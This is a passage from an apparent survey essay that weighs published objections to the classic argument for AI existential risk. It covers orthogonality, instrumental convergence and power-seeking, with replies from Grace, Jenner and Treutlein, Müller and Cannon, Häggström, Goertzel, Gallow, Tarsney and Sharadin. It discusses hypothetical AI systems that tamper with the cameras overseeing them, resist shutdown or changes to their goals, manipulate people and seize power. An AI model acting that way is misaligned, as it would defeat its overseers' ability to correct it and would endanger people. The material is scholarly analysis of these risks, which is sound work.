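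Seven weeks later, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They called a system goal-directed if it brings about some objective fairly reliably, whatever goes on inside it. They agreed that a system of reflexes could drive a car safely, but argued that people will also want AI to do things that all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease. A system that manages this must have found a method nobody knew. They argued that competition also makes objectives harder to achieve. For example, an election is harder to win when the other party also has a powerful AI. They expected many of the new methods to include gathering resources or manipulating people.

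Jenner and Treutlein's reply is good, but it changes the argument by deliberately leaving out utility maximization. Grace's objection therefore still applies to arguments that rely on it. The remaining dispute is over whether the objectives people choose will be hard enough to require dangerous methods, and whether developers will see the danger in time to back off.

### Grace on whether the goals will be bad

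People disagree about values even after long reflection, and we don't usually consider it a catastrophe when someone with slightly different values has influence. Grace therefore argues that an AI's values need only be close enough to ours, though nobody knows how close.

Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If we leave out one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standard might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Children can leave out the nose when they draw from memory, but programs that learn from thousands of photographs almost never do. She suspects that people formed their view of value when they expected programmers to write it by hand, and didn't revise it when machines began to learn from examples.

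Jenner and Treutlein accept that some small errors are harmless. Suppose an AI scores every outcome out of 100, and each score is within one point of the outcome's true value. If the AI picks the outcome with the highest score, at worst it has overrated that outcome by one point and underrated the best one by one point, so we lose at most two points. In general, if no error is larger than ε, the loss is at most 2ε.

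They worry about errors that are small in most cases but very large in a few. People who judge an AI by what their cameras show will give it good marks when things go well, and equally good marks when it has tampered with the cameras to make things look fine. A system that learned from those marks could judge nearly every case correctly and still prefer tampering, and a powerful system that searches for the highest score is likely to find that exception. The comparison with faces also fails in this case. A program can produce realistic faces by imitating photographs, but if it searches for the image that a face detector rates most highly, the result doesn't look like a face.

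I. J. Good's successors never settled how often training will leave such exceptions, but this reply does show that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Grace's point still holds for AI that imitates people, but it is much weaker for AI that searches for results no human has achieved. She also noted that only a machine with long-term goals has much reason to take over the universe, and that people rarely plan a century ahead. Jenner and Treutlein replied that a goal a few years away could be reason enough if a takeover took less than a year.

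### Grace on whether AI could overpower us

Introductions to AI risk often start from the idea that humans rule other animals because they are smarter. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organized. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. So we shouldn't expect one machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann to invent better weapons than a whole society can. It would also need money, legal rights and people's trust, which humans could withhold.

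Grace doesn't take this point as far as she could. She guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and working together, which would still leave it in a strong position.

Grace also doubts that most goals make world domination worthwhile. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that it would be a ridiculous way to find it. For AI, the question is how much easier a takeover would be, which can't be settled by observing that power is generally useful. Thorstad's later bank robbery example casts doubt on the same step, but Grace's objection, unlike his, no longer applies once power is easy enough to gain.

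Jenner and Treutlein reply that the abilities of a slightly superhuman system hardly matter, because people will keep building stronger ones until one can defeat humanity. In the discussion, a commenter pointed out that the strength needed to do this keeps rising. The commenter argued that a modern platoon might have conquered the Inca Empire, but no single soldier can conquer a modern state, and that people will have AI to help them keep other AI in check. One of the two conceded that their reply hadn't dealt with this well, but still thought that humans might own the economy on paper while gradually losing the ability to get what they want from it.

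Finally, Grace applied the whole argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and large ones can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations such as Walmart to end the world. Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations consist of people, who coordinate imperfectly and can't scale up their abilities as software can. Grace had anticipated this kind of answer, writing that if such differences save us from corporations, the argument about AI has to include them. The reply in effect supplies a missing premise, which improves the argument and shows that her complaint was fair.

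Grace ended up thinking existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would conclude it was overwhelmingly likely.

### The record up to 2022

The dates below show when these authors had made each objection public, although some of the objections are older.

| Objection | Premise or step attacked | Author | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability may grow without one system leaping ahead | Sudden arrival of human-level AI, which many versions of the singularity hypothesis assume | Garfinkel | 2018 |
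| Toy examples don't resemble machine learning | Human preferences are too subtle to teach a machine | Garfinkel | 2018 |
| Every behavior maximizes some utility function | Omohundro's route to instrumental convergence | Shah | December 2018 |
| Most possible designs being dangerous doesn't mean people will build one | Step from orthogonality and instrumental convergence to a forecast | Garfinkel, interviewed by Lempel and colleagues | July 2020 |
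| Agency and large-scale goals need their own argument | Instrumental convergence for any advanced AI | Ngo | September 2020 |
| Useful AI may be only weakly goal-directed | Superhuman AI will be goal-directed | Grace | August 2022 |
| Nearly human values may be good enough | Imperfect goals lead to catastrophe | Grace | August 2022 |
| Power comes mostly from society | Greater individual intelligence is enough to win | Grace | August 2022 |
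| Takeover costs too much for most goals | Step from useful means to seizing power | Grace | August 2022 |
| The same reasoning would condemn corporations | The argument as a whole | Grace | August 2022 |

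## Objections to the orthogonality thesis

Müller and Cannon wrote the best-known criticism of the orthogonality thesis, but like Garfinkel, they don't exactly deny it. They think that the thesis and the singularity claim are each true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means different things in the two, so combining them doesn't show that AI threatens humanity. Both were at Eindhoven University of Technology and count as outside academics, although Müller had earlier surveyed AI experts with Bostrom.

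### Two kinds of intelligence

People who make the singularity claim usually mean human intelligence and much more of it. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. But when Bostrom defends orthogonality, he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to a given end, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

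They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, a chess program looks for the best move, while an adult playing a small child may decide that winning isn't the goal.

In five lines, their argument is:

1. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.
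2. If both premises mean general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is false, because a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.
3. If both premises mean instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is false, because a system that only finds means to a given goal would stay within a narrow task and would not escape human control.
4. No other sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true.
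5. Therefore the standard argument is not sound.

The argument is valid because its first four lines cover every case. Line 4 is somewhat doubtful, because Müller and Cannon themselves suspect that the two kinds of intelligence lie on a continuum. But most of the dispute is about lines 2 and 3.

To show how the two lines work together, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Defenders of the classic argument expect it to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that winning by better play is more honorable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled basis for this distinction, and ask why a machine that can look far enough beyond the board to think of bribery can't also look at its own goal.

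### A machine that can reflect but has no reason to change

Müller and Cannon point out that a generally intelligent agent could revise its goals. But an agent that could revise its goals might still keep them, just as many people who could quit smoking still smoke. To refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent will give up certain goals.

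Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why an agent that can think about its goals might not change them. Häggström is a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who counts himself part of the AI safety community. He agrees that a superintelligent machine would be able to think about its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it decides, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Usually, it would therefore keep the goal it has.

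A machine can sometimes have reason to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine threatens a paperclip maximizer that it will destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer complies, the stronger machine will maintain a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, about the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer agrees at once because the deal leaves more paperclips than refusing would.

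Häggström also answers the question about AlphaGo+++, arguing that a machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. "Killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if "utility" means the number of Go games won. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can recognize that the claim is true and still carry on playing Go.

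Cannon posted the article on LessWrong and asked for criticism, and several readers made the same point in other ways. One asked people to imagine that everyone they love is locked in a secret prison and will go free only if white wins a certain game of Go. The player is in a simulation where the other "people" feel nothing. Anyone in that position would bribe the opponent, avoid being switched off, and dismiss the thought that bribery is dishonorable. The player understands ethics as well as anybody but has a stronger reason to win.

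Another reader said more directly that the orthogonality thesis is about combining intelligence with goals, and doesn't restrict what an agent believes about ethics. One of the paper's authors replied that they interpret the thesis to mean an agent cannot even consider ethical questions. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this. Müller and Cannon discuss an agent that sees what is right but has no motive to do it. They treat this as a possible repair to the argument, and say that anyone who adopts it no longer needs orthogonality. But such an agent combines high intelligence with a bad goal, which is what the thesis says is possible.

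Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. A reader replied that people mostly revise their means. Someone whose parents rewarded them for making paperclips might stop after leaving home, but they had probably wanted the approval, or just a quiet life, all along. Müller and Cannon conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other. Other readers pointed out that human intelligence is compatible with a wide range of lasting goals, from proving Fermat's last theorem to reaching nirvana. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much cleverer without changing sides.

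Line 3 also has problems. A robot sent for coffee has to consider stairs, closing times and its own off switch, because all of these affect whether the coffee arrives. Whether coffee is worth fetching doesn't affect that, so the boundary that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary follows from the goal. One LessWrong reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to their whole argument. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined, idealized agent that pursues a fixed reward in any environment but would need far too much computing power to build. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it can't show that an agent that does reason about its goals will keep them. That reply protects line 2 but weakens line 3 further, because AIXI is purely instrumental and isn't confined to a narrow task.

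Häggström and the forum readers have the stronger argument. Line 2 requires the further premise that reflection leads very intelligent agents away from dangerous goals, whatever goals they start with, and Müller and Cannon don't defend that premise. They said in the discussion that they had tried to avoid contested assumptions such as moral realism, which was reasonable but leaves line 2 unsupported.

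Their criticism does expose an assumption in the reply. Häggström's machine has one definite final goal and consults it before every decision. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't come to see that maximizing paperclips is a poor goal, Häggström answered that if it did, this was never really its goal. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Some machines may have no such goal, and their values could drift, but they could also drift toward values that are worse for us.

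### If there are moral truths

Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody wants, would supply the missing premise, but it isn't enough by itself. Häggström says that any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truth, and must act on it once it does. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute each one.

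*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. It argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and that a machine far cleverer than any human would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The post adds that such a machine would have to learn a lot of mathematics to take over the world. If it can discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, it would be strange for it to miss the truths about value. The post also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never apply it to its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

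The comparison between morality and mathematics is weaker than it looks. A good reasoner can find a false mathematical belief because it eventually contradicts something else the reasoner believes, but a wholehearted devotion to paperclips doesn't seem to contradict anything. If several sets of values are consistent, better reasoning may make a machine more consistent without bringing it closer to the right set. Someone who believes in moral truths can still accept this.

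Bostrom anticipated this objection in 2012. Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire would support the orthogonality thesis if it were true, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs and desires.

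More recently, Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answered two arguments that intelligence and morality are linked. The simpler one is that clever people tend to be better at moral thinking. Dung says supporters can point out that few of the great scientists of the twentieth century backed the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Dung replies that this argument rests on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The other argument combines moral realism with internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate the person who makes them. Dung thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

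Moral truth might not keep us safe even if a machine obeyed it. Suppose the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. The machine would then have reason to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considers this case in his 2014 book and suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and gives up the other galaxies. Müller and Cannon also grant that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction is best, though they add that we shouldn't then call it a "risk".

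Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and of the orthogonality thesis at nearly 50%, but still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity. Häggström similarly concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

This objection restates one that insiders had already discussed. Chalmers compared Kant's and Hume's views of the matter in 2010, and Bostrom answered the objection in 2012. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* (2017) later gave an academic version, questioning whether philosophers' growing alarm was justified even if a machine gained enormous knowledge. Häggström, an opponent of the objection, made it more precise in 2021 by listing exactly which conditions it needs.

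### Loosemore and Goertzel

Müller and Cannon suspect that a machine smart enough to conquer the world would also be smart enough to question its orders, as others had before them. In 2006 Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI able to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yampolskiy named the problem the "singularity paradox" in 2012.

Richard Loosemore, an outside academic at Wells College in New York State with no apparent post in the AI risk field, developed the complaint furthest in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore imagines its programmers objecting that its reasoning is fallible, as it knows, and that this plan is a perfect example of an error. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.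 Loosemore thinks such a machine would contain a contradiction, because it would know that it makes mistakes yet treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He expects it to notice this and redesign itself to be safe.

In the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader suggested that the problem is about goals. The nanny could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still not doubt its goal, because a goal isn't a belief that might turn out to be false. If its goal is to put human brains into a certain chemical state, the programmers' protest is evidence about the programmers but not a reason to stop. Loosemore's objection works against a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, since their protest is then evidence that it has got the goal wrong. Yudkowsky feared that even this machine might rewire the programmers' brains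 until they approved. Loosemore fairly asks why it would do that before checking with them, if its instructions include checking first.

Loosemore also objected to researchers who redefine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and then call a single-minded optimizer intelligent. This objection covers most of Müller and Cannon's charge about the two meanings. Insiders also knew the word was a problem. In *General purpose intelligence*, a defense of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote that "intelligence" had too many connotations and "instrumental rationality" would be better, but he kept the old word because everybody used it.

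In 2021, Müller and Cannon therefore sharpened a complaint made in 2006 and 2014 by turning it into a valid argument with separate premises. This made it much easier to see which premise was unsupported. They cite Yampolskiy's paradox but not Loosemore or Hibbard.

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same title, Ben Goertzel doubts that fixed goals describe any real mind well. As children grow up, they get better at getting what they want, but they also come to want quite different things. An AI may likewise outgrow the goals its programmers give it. Goertzel had earlier argued with Muehlhauser about a machine devoted to making Mickey Mouses, in an exchange that began with *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He thought it very unlikely that a vastly superhuman mind would organize itself around such a stupid goal.

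This is a better objection to Häggström's paperclip machine than anything in Müller and Cannon, because it attacks the assumption that the machine has a fixed final goal. It counts as a new weakness, since nobody cited here had given that reason against the thesis before. But it gives little reason to worry less about AI, because Goertzel largely agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI which starts out with human-friendly goals and freely rewrites itself will probably end up with different ones. He is more optimistic than they are about what happens next, but admits that nobody can quantify it.

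Goertzel is hard to classify as either an insider or an outside academic. His main work was building AI, at his company Novamente and on the open-source project OpenCog, but he also advised the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) in 2010 and organized a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012.

### Possible goals and probable goals

Goertzel's other objection has held up better. The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist "in principle". He writes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. To know whether to worry about AI, we need to know which goals very intelligent machines are likely to have.

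Goertzel had raised the problem in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), before Bostrom published the thesis under that name. He wrote that he couldn't find a clear argument for the "Scary Idea" anywhere and had to piece one together himself. One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't be friendly to humans. Goertzel can accept that, but he objects that people will build and teach the first advanced AI, and its successors will descend from it, so none of them will be random.

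Bostrom's 2012 paper contains a good deal that helps critics. He describes the agents on his graph as "logically possible", and says that we can still predict what a machine will want. If its designers know how to give it a stable goal, we can look at what they intend. If it is copied from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. His first step is to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, but neither this nor Bostrom's claim of logical possibility establishes how likely such agents are.

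About ten years after Bostrom's paper, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum separated three claims that people called the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that a very intelligent AI could have bad goals, a stronger one is that there is a substantial chance it will, and the strongest is that an AI's intelligence is almost no guide to its goals. Since only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, people who accept the strongest claim tend to infer that catastrophe is nearly certain. The writer suspected that many people argued for the weakest claim and then believed the strongest, and ran two small polls to check. In one, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Because the polls were so small and their results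 so different, they show only that the name confuses some people.

The essay also describes ways intelligence and good goals could go together in practice. The simplest is that developers don't want to wipe out the world. If safe goals are about as easy to build in as any others, most advanced AI will have them, even though countless minds with worse goals are possible.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that the goals we could live with are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so we should expect an AI not to have them unless we have a specific reason to think it will. But developers, like the engineers in Garfinkel's airplane example, are deliberately aiming for acceptable goals, and we can't infer from the thesis how likely they are to succeed. The second reply is that careful authors never used the thesis to show that AI will probably have bad goals. Yudkowsky, for example, followed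 a summary of the argument with separate reasons for thinking that good goals will be hard to build in. He therefore avoided the mistake in that passage, but this reply concedes the objection, because the argument now depends on those separate reasons.

This objection to the use of the thesis succeeds more clearly than any other. It doesn't challenge the thesis itself, which is still a good answer to people like Loosemore who expect a sufficiently clever machine to become safe by itself. As far as the known texts show, Goertzel was the first to publish it, in 2010. Garfinkel restated it in 2020 with his airplane windows analogy, and the forum essay sharpened it slightly by separating the three claims and trying to measure the confusion. People inside the field or close to it did nearly all of this work. Müller and Cannon didn't press the point, even though their own version of the argument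 goes straight from "can go with any goals" to an existential risk.

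## Objections to instrumental convergence from the theory of rational choice

Goertzel and Garfinkel objected that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers this a fair worry but sets it aside and supposes that a superintelligent agent's goals are random. He then uses decision theory to work out whether the agent would be likely to do the things on Bostrom's list, such as staying alive and gathering resources. Gallow had put a draft online by June 2023. He wrote the paper on a fellowship from CAIS, which makes him a hybrid critic.

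Gallow starts with the gap in Bostrom's formulation between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time to him and he might fail. Grace had already made much the same point in 2022 about controlling the universe, but the mathematics that follows in Gallow's paper goes well beyond anything she wrote.

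### An agent with random desires

Gallow calls his agent Sia. Sia's desires give a number to every "world", meaning a complete way that history could go, and the number is higher the more Sia would like that world. Sia takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from these numbers. We don't know what they are, so Gallow spreads probability over them under three conditions:

1. Every world has the same expected number, so we have no reason to think Sia will like one world more than another.
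2. A world is as likely to score a given amount above that expected number as the same amount below it.
3. The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes any other.

Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But when there are three or more actions, some may still be more likely than others to be the best.

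Suppose Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B or a fair coin toss between them, and cares only about which outcome it gets. If A is worth *a* and B is worth *b*, the toss is worth their average, (*a* + *b*)/2. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so the toss is never uniquely best, whatever Sia desires. Yet the toss beats A whenever *b* is larger than *a*, which happens half the time, and it beats B the other half.

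A real agent might also care how it gets an outcome. If Sia enjoys gambling, winning A on a toss is a different world from choosing A and has its own random value, so the toss can be the best option. It is still less likely to be best than either sure option, because its value is the average of two random values, and averages are extremely high less often than single values are. If all four values come from the same bell curve, the toss is best about 30% of the time and each sure option about 35%.

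Gallow proves a general version of this for bell curves. He measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. A sure thing scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71, and a lottery over a hundred equally likely worlds 0.1. The lower an action's score, the less likely it is to be Sia's best option, so Sia is biased toward actions that leave less to chance.

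Sia also has a bias toward keeping its desires. For example, Sia might soon have to choose between tea and coffee, and be able to first replace its desires with new ones that would make it choose tea. It should change them only if it prefers "tea with new desires" to both "tea with old desires" and "coffee with old desires". If the strengths of its desires for these three outcomes come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

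Finally, Sia tends to keep later choices open. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first day's prize is Sia's favorite only one time in ten, so Sia waits 90% of the time.

### From biases to catastrophe

Gallow doesn't think these biases show that catastrophe is the default outcome. None of them is a bias toward resources or technology as such. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose then. A plan to kill everyone depends on how people respond, which is hard to predict, even if a world without them might be more predictable. Other people also force Sia to make decisions, so getting rid of them could leave it with fewer choices.

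Keeping choices open is also different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because many plans involve playing at least one round and only one takes the safe option immediately.

The bias toward keeping desires looks more worrying, because Sia might resist anyone who wanted to shut it down and change its desires. But people might also help Sia get what it wants, depending on what that is.

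Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. This is a good warning, but it doesn't show that the biases are small. In the game with ten prizes, for example, Sia waits nine times out of ten.

The roulette example is also rather contrived, because the safe option ends all further choices, whereas usually death does that. It shows that an agent can keep its options open by risking its life, but Bostrom claimed only that survival is useful in a wide range of situations. Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false" because, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. Bostrom can accept that such decisions exist. Gallow does show that catastrophe doesn't follow from random desires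 and rationality alone.

### What the forum said about random desires

When Gallow posted his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comment, several readers objected to the independence condition. They argued that worlds that share features should get similar utilities. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips will probably also love one with a million and one, but under Gallow's condition we can't infer the second from the first. Sia therefore doesn't want *more* of anything, and wanting more of something is the most obvious reason to gather resources.

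When a different commenter doubted that the model matched reality, Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, as a charitable reading of the thesis in light of orthogonality, and asked which one he should use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who says that "most goals" favor power. One reader had already suggested, in outline, a distribution that gives similar worlds similar numbers.

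Another reader thought that most agents with random goals would start by gaining technology and resources, because these would give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that Sia is biased toward moves that open up more plans but also against plans whose results are hard to predict, and that he had no idea which bias would win. The reader answered that Gallow's result about pairs of actions compares complete plans, while the dispute is about first moves. In the reader's example, an agent can make a million small edits to the world, or spend its first move on better technology and then make 999,999 edits, each ten times as large. Any particular plan of small edits is as likely to beat any particular plan of large ones as to lose to it, but nearly all the best plans might still begin with better technology. The reader made the results certain and the number of available actions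 equal to keep Gallow's two biases out of the example.

This case works only if we also give up independence. If the values Sia assigns to different histories are unrelated, there is no reason to expect large edits to lead to better histories. Large edits give Sia a better chance of finding a history it likes a lot if similar histories have similar values. Together, the two objections show that Gallow's reassuring results depend heavily on his distribution, but not which distribution real AI will have. One critic of the draft thought the only non-arbitrary distribution was the one actual training produces, and saw no good reason to assume that it is malign.

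Gallow's proofs sharpened points that insiders had already made. Shah had observed in 2018 that any behavior fits some utility function, and Grace had doubted that most goals make takeover worthwhile. Gallow replaced those remarks with probabilities that others could check and dispute.

### Tarsney's partial defense

Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have overlooked something true. He defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

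Suppose one path leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another leads to a choice between A, B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, C is the favorite one time in three, and the agent then takes the path with more options. Otherwise the paths are equally good and it picks at random, so overall it takes the more powerful path two times in three. Some gains in power improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals, as extra money or computing power might. Tarsney proves that any agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will always choose gains of this kind.

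He applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could, with a little idealization, get the same result by doing nothing, so survival keeps every option that death offers and usually adds others. The same reasoning applies to information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never lowers expected utility.

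Gallow had warned that if "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his own results are elementary, but points out that they also apply when gaining power has drawbacks. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it, if the risk is small enough.

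Tarsney also assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. He drops independence but still treats all outcomes as interchangeable. His proofs for the kinds of power described so far don't need even that assumption, so they still work if similar outcomes have similar values, and the forum's objection to Gallow doesn't affect them.

Their main limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others. Tarsney tries broader definitions of power that count how many lotteries an agent has, regardless of which outcomes they contain. Some of these still predict which path a random agent is more likely to take, but he proves that no definition can do so for every pair of paths.

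We can't always tell which of two paths gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. On the other path, it can raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, compared with 5/6 on the other path. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/2 by raising its favorite's probability and only 1/3 by ruling out one of the others.

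Gallow had already remarked that we won't know what power looks like for Sia without knowing its ends, at least if power means the ability to achieve those ends. Tarsney's proof makes that remark more precise and extends it to broader definitions of power.

Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents that maximize expected utility to find such power tempting, unless the downsides of pursuing it are very large or they can already expect to do very well. If AI systems live among many strong rivals, as people do now, the thesis may predict little about their behavior. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that nobody fully understood how rivalry affects the thesis, and Tarsney has made that concession more precise. Instrumental convergence therefore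 supports the classic argument most if something like the singularity hypothesis is true, because a sudden lead over everyone else is the obvious route to near-absolute power.

Tarsney doesn't claim that an agent must take its power from other people. If some friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open how often this would lead an agent seeking power to try to disempower others.

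### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Nathaniel Sharadin, who wrote most of the paper as a fellow at CAIS, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He takes Bostrom to argue that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means.

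Sharadin argues that when we say an action promotes a goal, we should always name the alternative we are comparing it with. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it if he does nothing, while any attempt to follow up will ruin his chances. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal. But if the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can't promote any goal, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. Sharadin finds similar problems with two other baselines. Naming the alternative lets us say that doing nothing *rather than following up* promotes Artie's goal.

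We also have to specify the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if those are the agent's only two options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless those are the only things he can eat.

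A preference for extreme resources over *moderate* ones would be much more worrying, but many goals give an agent no reason to have it. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a dollar is as good as a million. Someone who wants to belong to the middle class is better off without the million.

Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. This doesn't help Bostrom either, because going from a million dollars to a million and one doesn't bring the world any closer to one where Sharadin has gum.

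The best reply is that some goals are open-ended. A machine calculating digits of pi can always use another computer. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Sharadin also distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them, since pursuing them is harder than pursuing moderate resources and can fail in worse ways.

Those are good answers, but modest goals may be less safe than he suggests. Bostrom's machine, whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, could use more resources to check its count. If the extra checks raise its chance of success from 99.99% to 99.999%, they promote its goal on Sharadin's own probabilistic account, which counts any increase. This problem doesn't arise in the gum example because he wants the gum immediately. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak, but a weak reason is enough if the machine has no reason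 against using the extra resources.

He is still right that an argument meant to hold for almost any goal can't rely only on examples of goals that reward endless accumulation. He credits Drexler, Grace, and Ngo and colleagues with similar points about goals that moderate resources can satisfy, so that part of his case restates earlier work, though his demand that we name the alternative makes it more precise.

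### Can it be rational to drop a goal?

Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this. Southan, who announced the paper on a forum under the name Rhyss, explained there that it came out of a project through the Future Impact Group and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so the three are arguably hybrid critics too.

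They use the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She didn't fail to act on her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. She never has a goal while failing to take the means to it, so she is never instrumentally irrational.

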